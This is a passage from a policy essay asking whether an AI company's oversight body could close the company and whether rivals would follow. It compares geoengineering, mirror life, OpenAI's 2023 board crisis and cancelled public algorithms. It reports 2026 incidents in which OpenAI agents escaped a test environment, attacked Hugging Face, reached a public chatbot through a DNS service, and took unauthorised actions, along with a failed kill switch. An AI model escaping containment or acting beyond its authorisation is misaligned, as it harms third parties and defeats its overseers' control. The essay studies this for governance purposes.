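
The committee then planned to consult people in Sweden, but the Saami Council refused to meet the researchers. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said that a dialogue would look like a negotiation over how to go ahead, and the council objected to such tests anywhere. Nobody had decided how much public support would be enough to resume. "We haven't crossed that bridge yet," a committee member told Grist. The consultation never took place, and a delay that was supposed to last until 2022 continued past that year.

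The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. In March 2024, Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and the committee published its final report the same day. Jinnah, who was on the committee, and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, attribute the cancellation to difficulties with public engagement and several technical problems. Keutsch told Scientific American (*High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*) that it was time to focus on other research. Nobody announced that the experiment was too dangerous or that its purpose had failed, so rivals had little reason to treat its end as a warning.

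Harvard didn't abandon the subject either. In the terms used for AI companies, it ended one project but kept the programme. Shaw and Stock said in *An Update on SCoPEx* that solar geoengineering research would continue at the university and that scientists were expected to reuse the balloon platform for unrelated work.

### What others did

People had warned from the start that someone less careful would step in. In 2021, the social scientist Holly Jean Buck told Grist that companies or the military might take over if open research kept failing. When SCoPEx ended, the climate economist Gernot Wagner said that responsible researchers who stopped would leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). Two companies seem to fit this prediction.

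Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. When Mexico said it would ban geoengineering, the company moved to Nevada and California. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin) reports that it had released about 0.1 tons by 2025. That is roughly fifty times as much as the chalk Harvard's team had planned to use on a flight. The company launched balloons as recently as February 2026, though *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

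Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious competitor. It has raised $75 million and hired lobbyists in Washington, according to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. It hopes to sell its technology to governments. In 2023 it told investors that it could earn about $1.5 billion a year by 2035, but it says that plan is now out of date. For years it required outside scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements. It first disclosed in May that its particles are made of silica, according to Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. The company told E&E News, in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, that it would start by testing the particles inside an aircraft, without releasing them into the air. Poulin could not establish whether it has done any outdoor tests.

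It is hard to blame Harvard for Make Sunsets or Stardust. Make Sunsets launched its first balloons in 2022 and Stardust's founders started the company in March 2023, both before SCoPEx stopped, so both companies would have existed anyway. Chalmin, writing for a group that opposes geoengineering, found that funding for the field almost tripled in 2025, but continued warming and fading hopes of limiting it to 1.5°C could also explain the increase. More than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

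Some of the later work is at least as open as Harvard's. The British government agency ARIA is spending about £57 million on the subject. Its projects include five small outdoor experiments, and an independent committee oversees them. Talati, who sits on that committee, points out that it has no authority over research ARIA doesn't fund.

SCoPEx seems to have had a clearer effect on how openly scientists work. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, who chaired Harvard's committee for a time, quotes a lead investigator as saying that if the team tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". In April 2024, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. They had kept the plans quiet to avoid protests. The city council learned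 of the experiment from the press and stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

Public opposition has stopped university scientists, who depend on local permission and their institutions' reputations, but has done less to stop companies with private investors. Similarly, an AI company's closure would probably influence the most cautious developers most, and those whose work worried the company's board least.

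### Mirror life

Many of the molecules life depends on can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Scientists warned about such life forms as early as 1992, according to BBC Science Focus.

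The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts that in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* of the danger mirror life would pose to people, animals and plants. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. They now believe that nobody is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and several American funders have confirmed that they won't pay for such work.

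In February 2025, nearly 100 experts signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Ecoticias reports that a UNESCO committee later recommended a worldwide moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a first step towards government action.

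The mirror-life case offers some encouragement to supporters of closing an AI company. The scientists gave up their own goal, so nobody could easily accuse them of exaggerating the danger to get research money, and funders and international bodies listened within months. But they gave up far less than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would by closing. Nobody has had a real opportunity to defect, either, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts that 10 to 30 years away.

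The disagreement over the steps that lead to mirror life is harder to settle. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists continue to work on them. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins, could produce such molecules in quantity, but it would also bring mirror bacteria closer. Some scientists regard it as a red line, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). If scientists can't agree on where to stop, they may keep their promise not to build mirror life but still make it much easier for someone else to build it.

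### Why some stops spread

The table compares these fields with frontier AI on five conditions that seem to matter. The entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1, 2012 | Solar geoengineering | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do it | A growing number | Few | Many, for a small release | None yet | Few, often months apart |
| Main source of money | Public grants | Public grants | Donors, governments and investors | Public grants and donors | Investors and customers |
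| Cost of entry | Low and falling | High | Low for balloons, high for a full system | Very high | Billions of dollars |
| Visibility | Results published | Results published | Varies; balloons are easy to hide | Early steps published | Releases visible, training mostly hidden |
| Commercial reward | Still distant | Small | Large, if governments buy | Small | Already enormous |
| Did others stop? | Yes | Yes | Some universities did, companies didn't | Yes, so far | |

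Commercial reward and control of funding seem to matter most. Scientists in the first two cases stopped when little money was at stake and public funders could punish anyone who ignored the eventual rules. In geoengineering, the companies that carried on had their own investors and hoped for large profits. But these are only a handful of cases, and the conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each one matters.

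Stopping one AI project seems unlikely to stop the others, because the rewards are already enormous and no single funder supports all the leading developers. The nearest equivalent to the NIH's control of grants is probably control of chips. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company. Governments could enforce a stop through those suppliers, but a board that closes its own company can't.

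Stopping one AI project is more likely to stop the activity because there are only a few leading developers. They can negotiate with one another, as the flu researchers did, and the cost of entry makes it hard for newcomers to replace a company that leaves. But that cost doesn't deter rivals who have already paid it, and they have a reason to continue until they earn their money back.

People are more willing to stop if they can check that others have stopped too. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause would have had trouble publishing the results, and most academics gain little from an experiment they can't publish. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model it trains in secret and uses only for its own research. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

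Judging by these cases, an AI company that closed alone would be unlikely to make its strongest rivals stop. That doesn't establish that all its work would move to them, and *d*, the risk added by successors, depends on how much would. It also doesn't rule out a response from governments. Berg's decision in 1971 changed little at first, but three years later the same worries led to a pause across the field and a federal committee.

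### What would settle the question for AI

One real closure would be much better evidence than any comparison with biology, but only if somebody had recorded rivals' plans beforehand. AI companies are always hiring and training larger models, so a rival that did both after a closure might have planned to anyway. If developers let in the outside evaluators Amodei has proposed, they could keep confidential records of training schedules and compare them with what happened. Researchers could then look for hiring and larger training runs in the year after the closure.

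| What to check | Sign that the work moved | Sign that it ended or the stop spread |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Most join rivals and build models there | Many leave the field or study safety |
| Customers | They spend as much with rivals | They spend less on AI overall |
| Chips and data centres | Rivals take them over for training | They go to other uses |
| Rivals' training | On schedule or early | Later or smaller than planned |
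| Governments | No change in policy | New limits that they had previously refused |

Closing a company may not end its work. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had been trying to build some of the most advanced models. Inflection largely stopped trying to build them, but its former staff went on building models at Microsoft. However, Inflection changed course for commercial reasons. Staff who had just heard their directors say that the work was too dangerous might decide not to continue it elsewhere.

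Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 could show where customers go. Cloud providers and large customers could compare spending on rival models before, during and after the withdrawal. These figures would show little about research, and customers who would otherwise switch may wait if they expect a service to return.

Anthropic's six-week training delay and OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 are closer to a voluntary stop. Researchers could check whether any rival slowed down in response. If none did, that would be only weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a closure, because a rival has little reason to change its plans when the other company will resume work in a few weeks.

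Before ending a project, a board could also find out more about what rivals would do by asking them to promise in writing to stop if its company did. It would need legal advice first, since competition law restricts agreements between competitors. A refusal would be hard to interpret, because every company benefits from appearing determined to continue. But if even one leading rival signed, the board would have a specific reason to expect less of the work to move to other companies.

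## Whether an oversight body can make its decision hold

A board that decides to end a project still has to get its own company to obey, which can be hard. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then agreed to take him back four days later. They had voted to replace him and expected the company to carry on under somebody else, though people sometimes remember the episode as an attempt to shut OpenAI down.

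### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Two, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, helped run the business. The other four were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora. All four had come to distrust Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

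On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman on a call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, they briefed Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of OpenAI's commercial business, shortly after telling Altman. They gave other investors no notice, and OpenAI's managers learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned by the end of the day.

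Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive but soon tried to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

Investors were pressing the board too. Some were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's stock at zero. Microsoft was central to the talks about Altman's return but also prepared for them to fail. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in a statement quoted by The Ticker that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

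On Monday, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Early that day, a majority of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), and the total later passed 700. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

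OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that it had agreed in principle to Altman's return, according to Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023). D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat on the board, according to Windows Central's *Strange Sam Altman saga concludes with Altman back as OpenAI CEO* (2023). It gave up that seat in 2024 because of antitrust concerns.

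The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that the review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. The directors therefore had the legal power to act, but they badly misjudged how people would react.

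### What the revolt says about a dissolution vote

To replace a chief executive, a board needs the rest of the company to keep working. OpenAI's directors depended on the employees who were threatening to leave, so the threat was very effective. A board that wants to dissolve a company needs far fewer people: engineers to shut the systems down safely, staff to look after customers in the meantime, and accountants and lawyers to deal with creditors. Employees who threaten to resign if the company is closed therefore have little leverage.

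But a mass departure could still defeat the purpose of closing. During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft could carry on by itself if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had dissolved OpenAI that week, most of its research might have moved to Microsoft within a month. Authority over the work would then have passed from the board to a much larger company with no comparable duty to OpenAI's mission.

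However, the letter is weaker evidence than it seems from the number of signatures. The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign", which committed nobody to leaving. Signing carried little risk, especially after most colleagues had signed and Microsoft had promised jobs. Nobody knows how many would have left, or how many Microsoft could have hired before some took better offers elsewhere. The directors had to guess, and they evidently found the threat credible enough to give way.

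The case also can't show how employees would respond to a closure for safety reasons, because the directors gave no safety reasons for dismissing Altman. They accused him of a lack of candour and gave staff no examples. If they had shown their researchers convincing evidence that the next model would be uncontrollable, some might have sided with the board. But a closure would have cost employees more than Altman's dismissal did, since their shares would have become almost worthless.

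A dissolution would also take longer. In 2023 the directors acted in one evening, and their opponents reversed the decision within a few days. Managers, staff and investors would have weeks to organise before the stockholders voted on a dissolution, though the board could use that time to explain itself.

### Why the legal power was not enough

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation of why the board lost. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies abandon their social aims, a process they call "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company and plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean but knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, and so accepts the money. Directors who foresee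 this start polluting first, to keep the bidder away.

Their remedies take power away from shareholders, for example by giving some shares more votes than others or by entrenching a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted versions of this. The chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI start-up depends on skilled researchers and enormous computing power, and both are scarce.
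2. It doesn't have enough cash to pay for them, so it pays partly in shares or rights to future profits.
3. The researchers and the computing suppliers then gain from the company's growth, as ordinary investors do.
4. Unlike ordinary investors, they can also cripple the company by withdrawing what they provide.
5. Rules that protect the board from shareholders do nothing to stop them.

The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". OpenAI's employees had a great deal at stake. In February 2024, Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, bought shares from them at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million. Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, and much of its investment is thought to have been credit for its cloud computing services.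 Altman had said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

This account explains why nobody needed to challenge the directors' authority in court. Staff and investors could leave the directors in full legal control of a company with hardly any researchers and no computers. It is less convincing about why the employees rebelled, which the chapter presents only as speculation. People who cared about their shares would have signed the letter, but so would people who admired Altman, feared for their jobs or were angry that nobody had explained the decision.

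It matters which motive was strongest. If most employees were defending their shares, a board would face the same revolt over any decision that threatened the company's value, however well it explained itself. If they were mainly angry that they were told so little, a better prepared board might have made its decision hold. The chapter suggests that OpenAI's directors were too far from the company's daily work to anticipate how employees and Microsoft would react, which fits WilmerHale's finding. That would be a reason to give an oversight body its own staff inside the company.

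Since the chapter appeared, Anthropic's shares have begun trading publicly, so employees will be able to sell them more easily. Employees who have sold have less to lose from a closure, but also less reason to stay and help with one. Anthropic still depends on Google and Amazon for computing power, and both have invested heavily in the company and own part of it.

### Paying people to accept a stop

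The chapter considers ways to weaken the superstakeholders' interest in growth. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from its mission might overrate it. The chapter suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be a better judge. The usual three-year period for such awards is also too short for dangers that might take a decade to appear, and few recruits would accept a longer one.

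A company could also borrow on unusual terms and pay its employees in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission. That conversion would penalize existing shareholders, because the new shares would reduce the value of theirs. However, very few investors would lend on these terms, and AI companies need far more capital than those investors have.

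None of these schemes is designed for closing the company. An employee who earns extra shares for safety still loses them all if the company closes for safety reasons. A board that wanted staff to cooperate with a closure would do better to promise cash, held outside the company where creditors couldn't claim it. At a hypothetical company with 4,000 employees, a year's pay at $500,000 each would cost $2 billion. A leading developer could afford that if it started saving early. The payment would keep people at work through the wind-down, but a rival could hire them once it ended. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

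Money can buy a few months of orderly closing but probably nothing more, so the board would still have to persuade its researchers that the work shouldn't continue anywhere.

### When the body ends instead

Google's external council had less to bargain with than OpenAI's board. Some of its eight members might have given Google useful advice, but Google could stay in business without them. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Employees also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. Google disbanded the council in 2019 after nine days, before the first of the four meetings planned for that year.

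Google did need its employees, who had won a bigger argument the year before. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. They had no formal power over the contract, but their protest led Google not to renew it. The Pentagon continued the work with other companies.

Axon's ethics board had more influence than Google's council, at least for a time. In 2019, it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, because the technology was unreliable and worked less well on some groups of people than others. Axon agreed, and gave up a product that police forces might well have bought.

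Three years later, the board considered Taser-carrying drones for police, and a majority advised against even a limited trial. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. This plan led nine members to resign, and within a few days Smith had paused it. The resignations and the pause came so close together, and amid so much public criticism, that it is hard to say how much the resignations influenced his decision.

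The company wanted only the members' good reputation, and the members could use that as leverage only once. The earlier halt on face recognition also outlasted the board that had asked for it, but it eventually ended. In December 2025, after the company had waited six years, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list. By then, most of the people who had argued against the technology no longer held positions from which they could object.

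The US Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had the most powerful members of the three. The department set it up in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Its members included Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai. In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration ended the terms of everyone on the department's advisory committees, which ended the board. Although its members ran some of the world's most valuable companies, the board had only the authority the department gave it.

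All three bodies only gave advice, so what happened to them is weak evidence about a body that can appoint directors or block a release. OpenAI's old board had much more power, but three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman also lost their seats.

### OpenAI's stops in 2026

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work three times in 2026, and each time the decision held. After its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks. According to the company's own August account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

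The company gave a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August, it had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its risk policy. It began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, and estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

On 20 September, a model escaped again during a test of searching for information. It was not supposed to have internet access. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent could reach a service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped its most capable models altogether until it had closed the gap and tested the system against further attacks. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing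 frontier AI risk*.

In the third stop, OpenAI said on 28 September that it was holding back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but was also too inclined to do things nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

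### Who gave the orders

| Stop | Who explained it in public | Known part played by the board or its committee |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, July and August | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | None |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI | None |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None |

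OpenAI presented all three as the company's own decisions and didn't say who gave the order. The explanations came from managers and technical staff. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Pachocki describing "an incredible feeling of urgency". The company's August account mentions neither the board nor the Safety and Security Committee.

The committee may have been privately involved in these stops. Outsiders learned of its two earlier delays from Kolter's testimony in court, and similar evidence could emerge about these stops. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Under that procedure, managers would probably order a pause and the committee would hear about it.

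OpenAI seems to be strengthening this arrangement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it held back its model, proposes requiring developers to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the document, such as a head of research or research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, training would pause automatically. These are useful protections, since a single worried manager could stop a run that the others wanted, but the managers in all these roles work for the chief executive.

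The pauses held partly because nobody resisted them. Managers ordered them, researchers had raised many of the concerns, and everyone expected the work to resume. Altman was also calling for the whole industry to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

A stop can fail for technical reasons even when managers want it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI has since said that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An oversight body would need that system at least as much as managers do, because it would have fewer people on site to pull out cables.

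### Algorithms that public agencies gave up

Governments have ended many automated systems that score, rank or flag people. *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (Redden, Brand, Sander and Warne, Data Justice Lab, Cardiff University, 2022) examined 61 of these systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Agencies cancelled them, often for more than one reason. Some systems didn't work well enough, and some agencies became worried about privacy or discrimination. Lawsuits, press investigations and protests also contributed to some cancellations.

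*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) looked at 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of harm it had done or might do. It divided the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Somebody notices a harm, works out what causes it and tells other people. Critics then argue with the system's owner, who decides to abandon it and switches it off. The phases can repeat, for instance when the owner makes a small change and critics find that the harm continues.

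Individual cases show how different the last push can be:

- **A court.** In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for flagging possible welfare and tax fraud, violated the right to privacy. The government stopped using it and did not appeal.
- **A budget.** That April, the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen. The police chief blamed the cost and the pandemic. A year earlier, the inspector general who reports to the city's police commission had been unable to establish whether it worked.
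- **An ethics committee.** In the same year, West Midlands Police in England was testing a system to predict who would commit serious violence. Developers found a coding error that had made it look much more accurate than it was. The force's independent ethics committee then rejected it unanimously.

The ethics committee in the West Midlands did its job, and the police force didn't put the system into use. But the developers had already found the error, the system wasn't already in operation, and no investors stood to lose money. In Los Angeles, the inspector general gave a good reason to stop, but the police chief didn't act until a year later and gave a different reason. Oversight bodies may often have this kind of influence, which a list of official reasons wouldn't show.

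These studies can't show how likely a harmful system is to be stopped, because they cover only systems that had already ended. They probably also miss proposals that a committee rejected in private.

Perez's study of AI incidents avoids the first problem by including systems that nobody stopped. Organisations chose to withdraw systems in about 6 per cent of the incidents, so internal oversight bodies could have caused withdrawals in at most 6 per cent. The true share is probably far smaller, since most companies have no such body and Perez counted every kind of voluntary withdrawal. Nobody seems to have counted how often an oversight body's vote has ended a system against the wishes of the people running it, but the few known examples suggest that this is rare.

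### Preparing for an order that people resist

OpenAI's directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the first tried to bring Altman back. A board planning a closure should get someone's agreement beforehand to run the company while it closes. It should also be ready to show employees the evidence within hours of announcing the decision. The board may need to keep the plan secret until then, because managers who learn of it could remove the directors or copy the models, but secrecy does much more harm after the announcement.

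The board also needs to know who else can continue the work. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft extended Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Directors who wanted to close OpenAI because its models were dangerous would need to find out whether those rights survive a dissolution. If the rights do survive, the directors would have to negotiate with Microsoft before voting or accept that the models would stay in use.

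A developer's dependence on a computing supplier could help its oversight body. Microsoft had power over OpenAI in 2023 because it supplied the company's servers. A contract could give an oversight body similar power by requiring the supplier to cut off training when the body orders it, even if managers object. This arrangement would work best with a supplier that owned no shares in the developer, but such suppliers are hard to find at the scale the leading developers need. The contract would also need safeguards against forged or mistaken orders.

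Outsiders could test whether a body can make its decisions hold by asking four questions about a past order. Did the managers oppose it? Did it take effect? Did it stay in force until the body itself chose to lift it? Did the members who gave the order keep their seats for, say, another year? The cases compare as follows.

| Order | Managers opposed it | It took effect | It lasted until the body lifted it | Members kept their seats |
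|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Yes | For a few days | No | One of four |
| Axon's board advises against face recognition, 2019 | No, they accepted the advice | Yes | No, testing began after the board had gone | Yes, until most resigned in 2022 |
| OpenAI's stops, 2026 | No, they announced them | Yes | Managers appear to have decided | The body had no known part |

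No AI company's oversight body is known to have passed all four. Kolter's committee may have come closest with its two delays, but he reported no pushback.

A rehearsed halt would test the equipment and the chain of command, but managers who know that training will restart in an hour have no reason to resist. A real dispute over something small would be a better test. If the committee required a month's delay to a release that Altman publicly wanted, and computing records from outside the company showed that nobody had used the model with customers that month, people would have good evidence that the committee could enforce a halt. They would still have to guess whether it could enforce dissolution, because staff and investors who put up with a month's delay would have far more reason to fight the end of the company.

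## How people judge whether an ending was a success

Even if a board decides to close its company and everyone complies, most people might still call the closure a failure. This matters because directors who expect only blame have less reason to close it, and a government is unlikely to treat a closure as a warning if it looks like an ordinary collapse. The best evidence on how people judge an ending comes from charities, some of which have closed deliberately and explained why.

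### Closing after a win

Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 with the single goal of winning same-sex marriage throughout the United States. The Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in June 2015, and Wolfson began to close the organisation. Reason, an American magazine, reported that most of the 30 or so staff would leave by December and a small group would stay until February. According to Dallas Voice, the staff gave the organisation's archives to Yale and built a website of lessons for other campaigns.

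The staff who lost their jobs when Freedom to Marry closed called the closing a triumph. Wolfson had always wanted to lose his job, because that would mean he had won, according to HuffPost's *Freedom To Marry Shares Lessons From Victorious Equality Campaign*. Associations Now (2015) repeated a remark by Cameron Tolle, who ran the group's digital campaigns, that the staff were "the happiest unemployed people in the country right now". It helped that other nonprofits were already hiring them by October (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015).

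It was unusually easy to tell that Freedom to Marry had succeeded, because it had one goal and a court had granted it. Marriage Equality USA also closed and considered its mission accomplished, according to PinkNews' *Equal marriage lobbying group shutting down after 20 years* (2016). Success was harder to judge for groups with broader goals. The Empire State Pride Agenda, a New York gay rights group, announced in December 2015 that it had fulfilled its mission, but the state legislature didn't ban discrimination against transgender people until 2019.

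A victory may also need defending. In 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court should reconsider its marriage ruling, and Congress responded with a law that protects existing marriages. Freedom to Marry had closed by then, but other groups were there to lobby for the law. The same problem arises with diseases. *Transition Planning For After Polio Eradication* (Rutter, Hinman and colleagues, 2017) concluded that once the worldwide campaign against polio succeeds, somebody will have to continue some of its work, which was costing $1 billion a year in total, to keep the world free of the disease. So a board that wants to close because its purpose is complete should first find out who will maintain the result.

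Chuck Feeney, the businessman who founded The Atlantic Philanthropies, wanted to give his money away while he was alive, a goal that needs no further work once it is met. In 2002 the trustees decided that the foundation would operate for a fixed term, according to its *Our Story*. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away more than $8 billion. Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) praised Feeney as the prototype of the billionaire who gives away a whole fortune in his lifetime.

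*A Living Legacy*, on The Atlantic Philanthropies' own website, describes the foundation's closing as the successful completion of "its mission of spending out its entire endowment". Anyone can check that claim against the accounts, but by this standard Atlantic would have succeeded even if every grant had been useless. An AI company that closed could make the same mistake if it declared success because it had deleted its models on schedule, without asking whether anyone was safer.

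### A new cause after polio

Activists rarely close their organisations after winning. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist quoted in Reason, said they far more typically find a new cause, and he gave the March of Dimes as the classic example.

Franklin Roosevelt founded the March of Dimes in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. Its volunteers raised money through some 3,100 local chapters, and it paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which the American government licensed in April 1955. The foundation then had to decide what to do with thousands of enthusiastic volunteers. The sociologist David Sills considered this question in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, and argued that an organisation could continue after its original goal by adopting a new one, which he called a succession of goals. In July 1958, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, announced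 that it would turn to birth defects, according to a history by the March of Dimes.

The best argument for the change is that the foundation had spent twenty years building an organisation that would have been very hard to rebuild. It had volunteers in every part of the country, a method of raising small donations and committees that knew how to fund medical research, all of which were useful against other diseases. The foundation went on to campaign for immunisation against rubella, which can harm babies in the womb. *March of Dimes Foundation* (Walani and Biermann, 2017) credits it with an active part in promoting newborn screening and the addition of folic acid to grain, which prevents some birth defects. Walani and Biermann worked for the foundation, but these are real achievements, and closing in 1955 would have put them at risk.

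The argument against is that the foundation chose a cause to suit an organisation that already existed. At first it chose too many causes. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, found that it lost donations, volunteers and public support after it broadened its mission, and recovered only after it concentrated on birth defects. Mary Lasker, who campaigned for medical research, thought it had picked the wrong cause. O'Connor had told reporters that mental health was the country's greatest problem and that the foundation might take it up. Lasker called it "a great shame" that he did not, in an oral history at Columbia University.

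The later causes were also harder to finish. In 2003 the March of Dimes set out to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15 per cent by 2010. The rate kept rising, and the foundation extended the campaign to 2020.

The change of cause probably did good overall, but we can't tell whether it was better than closing without knowing what the donors and volunteers would have done instead. A board considering such a change could ask whether anyone would found the organisation today for the new cause. An AI developer that stopped building models and became a safety institute might well pass this test, since its researchers and computers would be useful for safety work. But the change would also give it a reason to survive, so outsiders should check how much of its old work it had given up.

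### The end of No Lean Season

Farm workers in northern Bangladesh often go hungry in the weeks before the autumn harvest, when there is little paid work and food is expensive. Evidence Action, an American charity, ran a programme called No Lean Season that gave them interest-free loans of about $12 to travel to places with jobs. The idea looked very promising in small trials in 2008 and 2014, where such offers raised the share of households that sent someone away to work by 22 to 40 percentage points, from a base of about 35 per cent.

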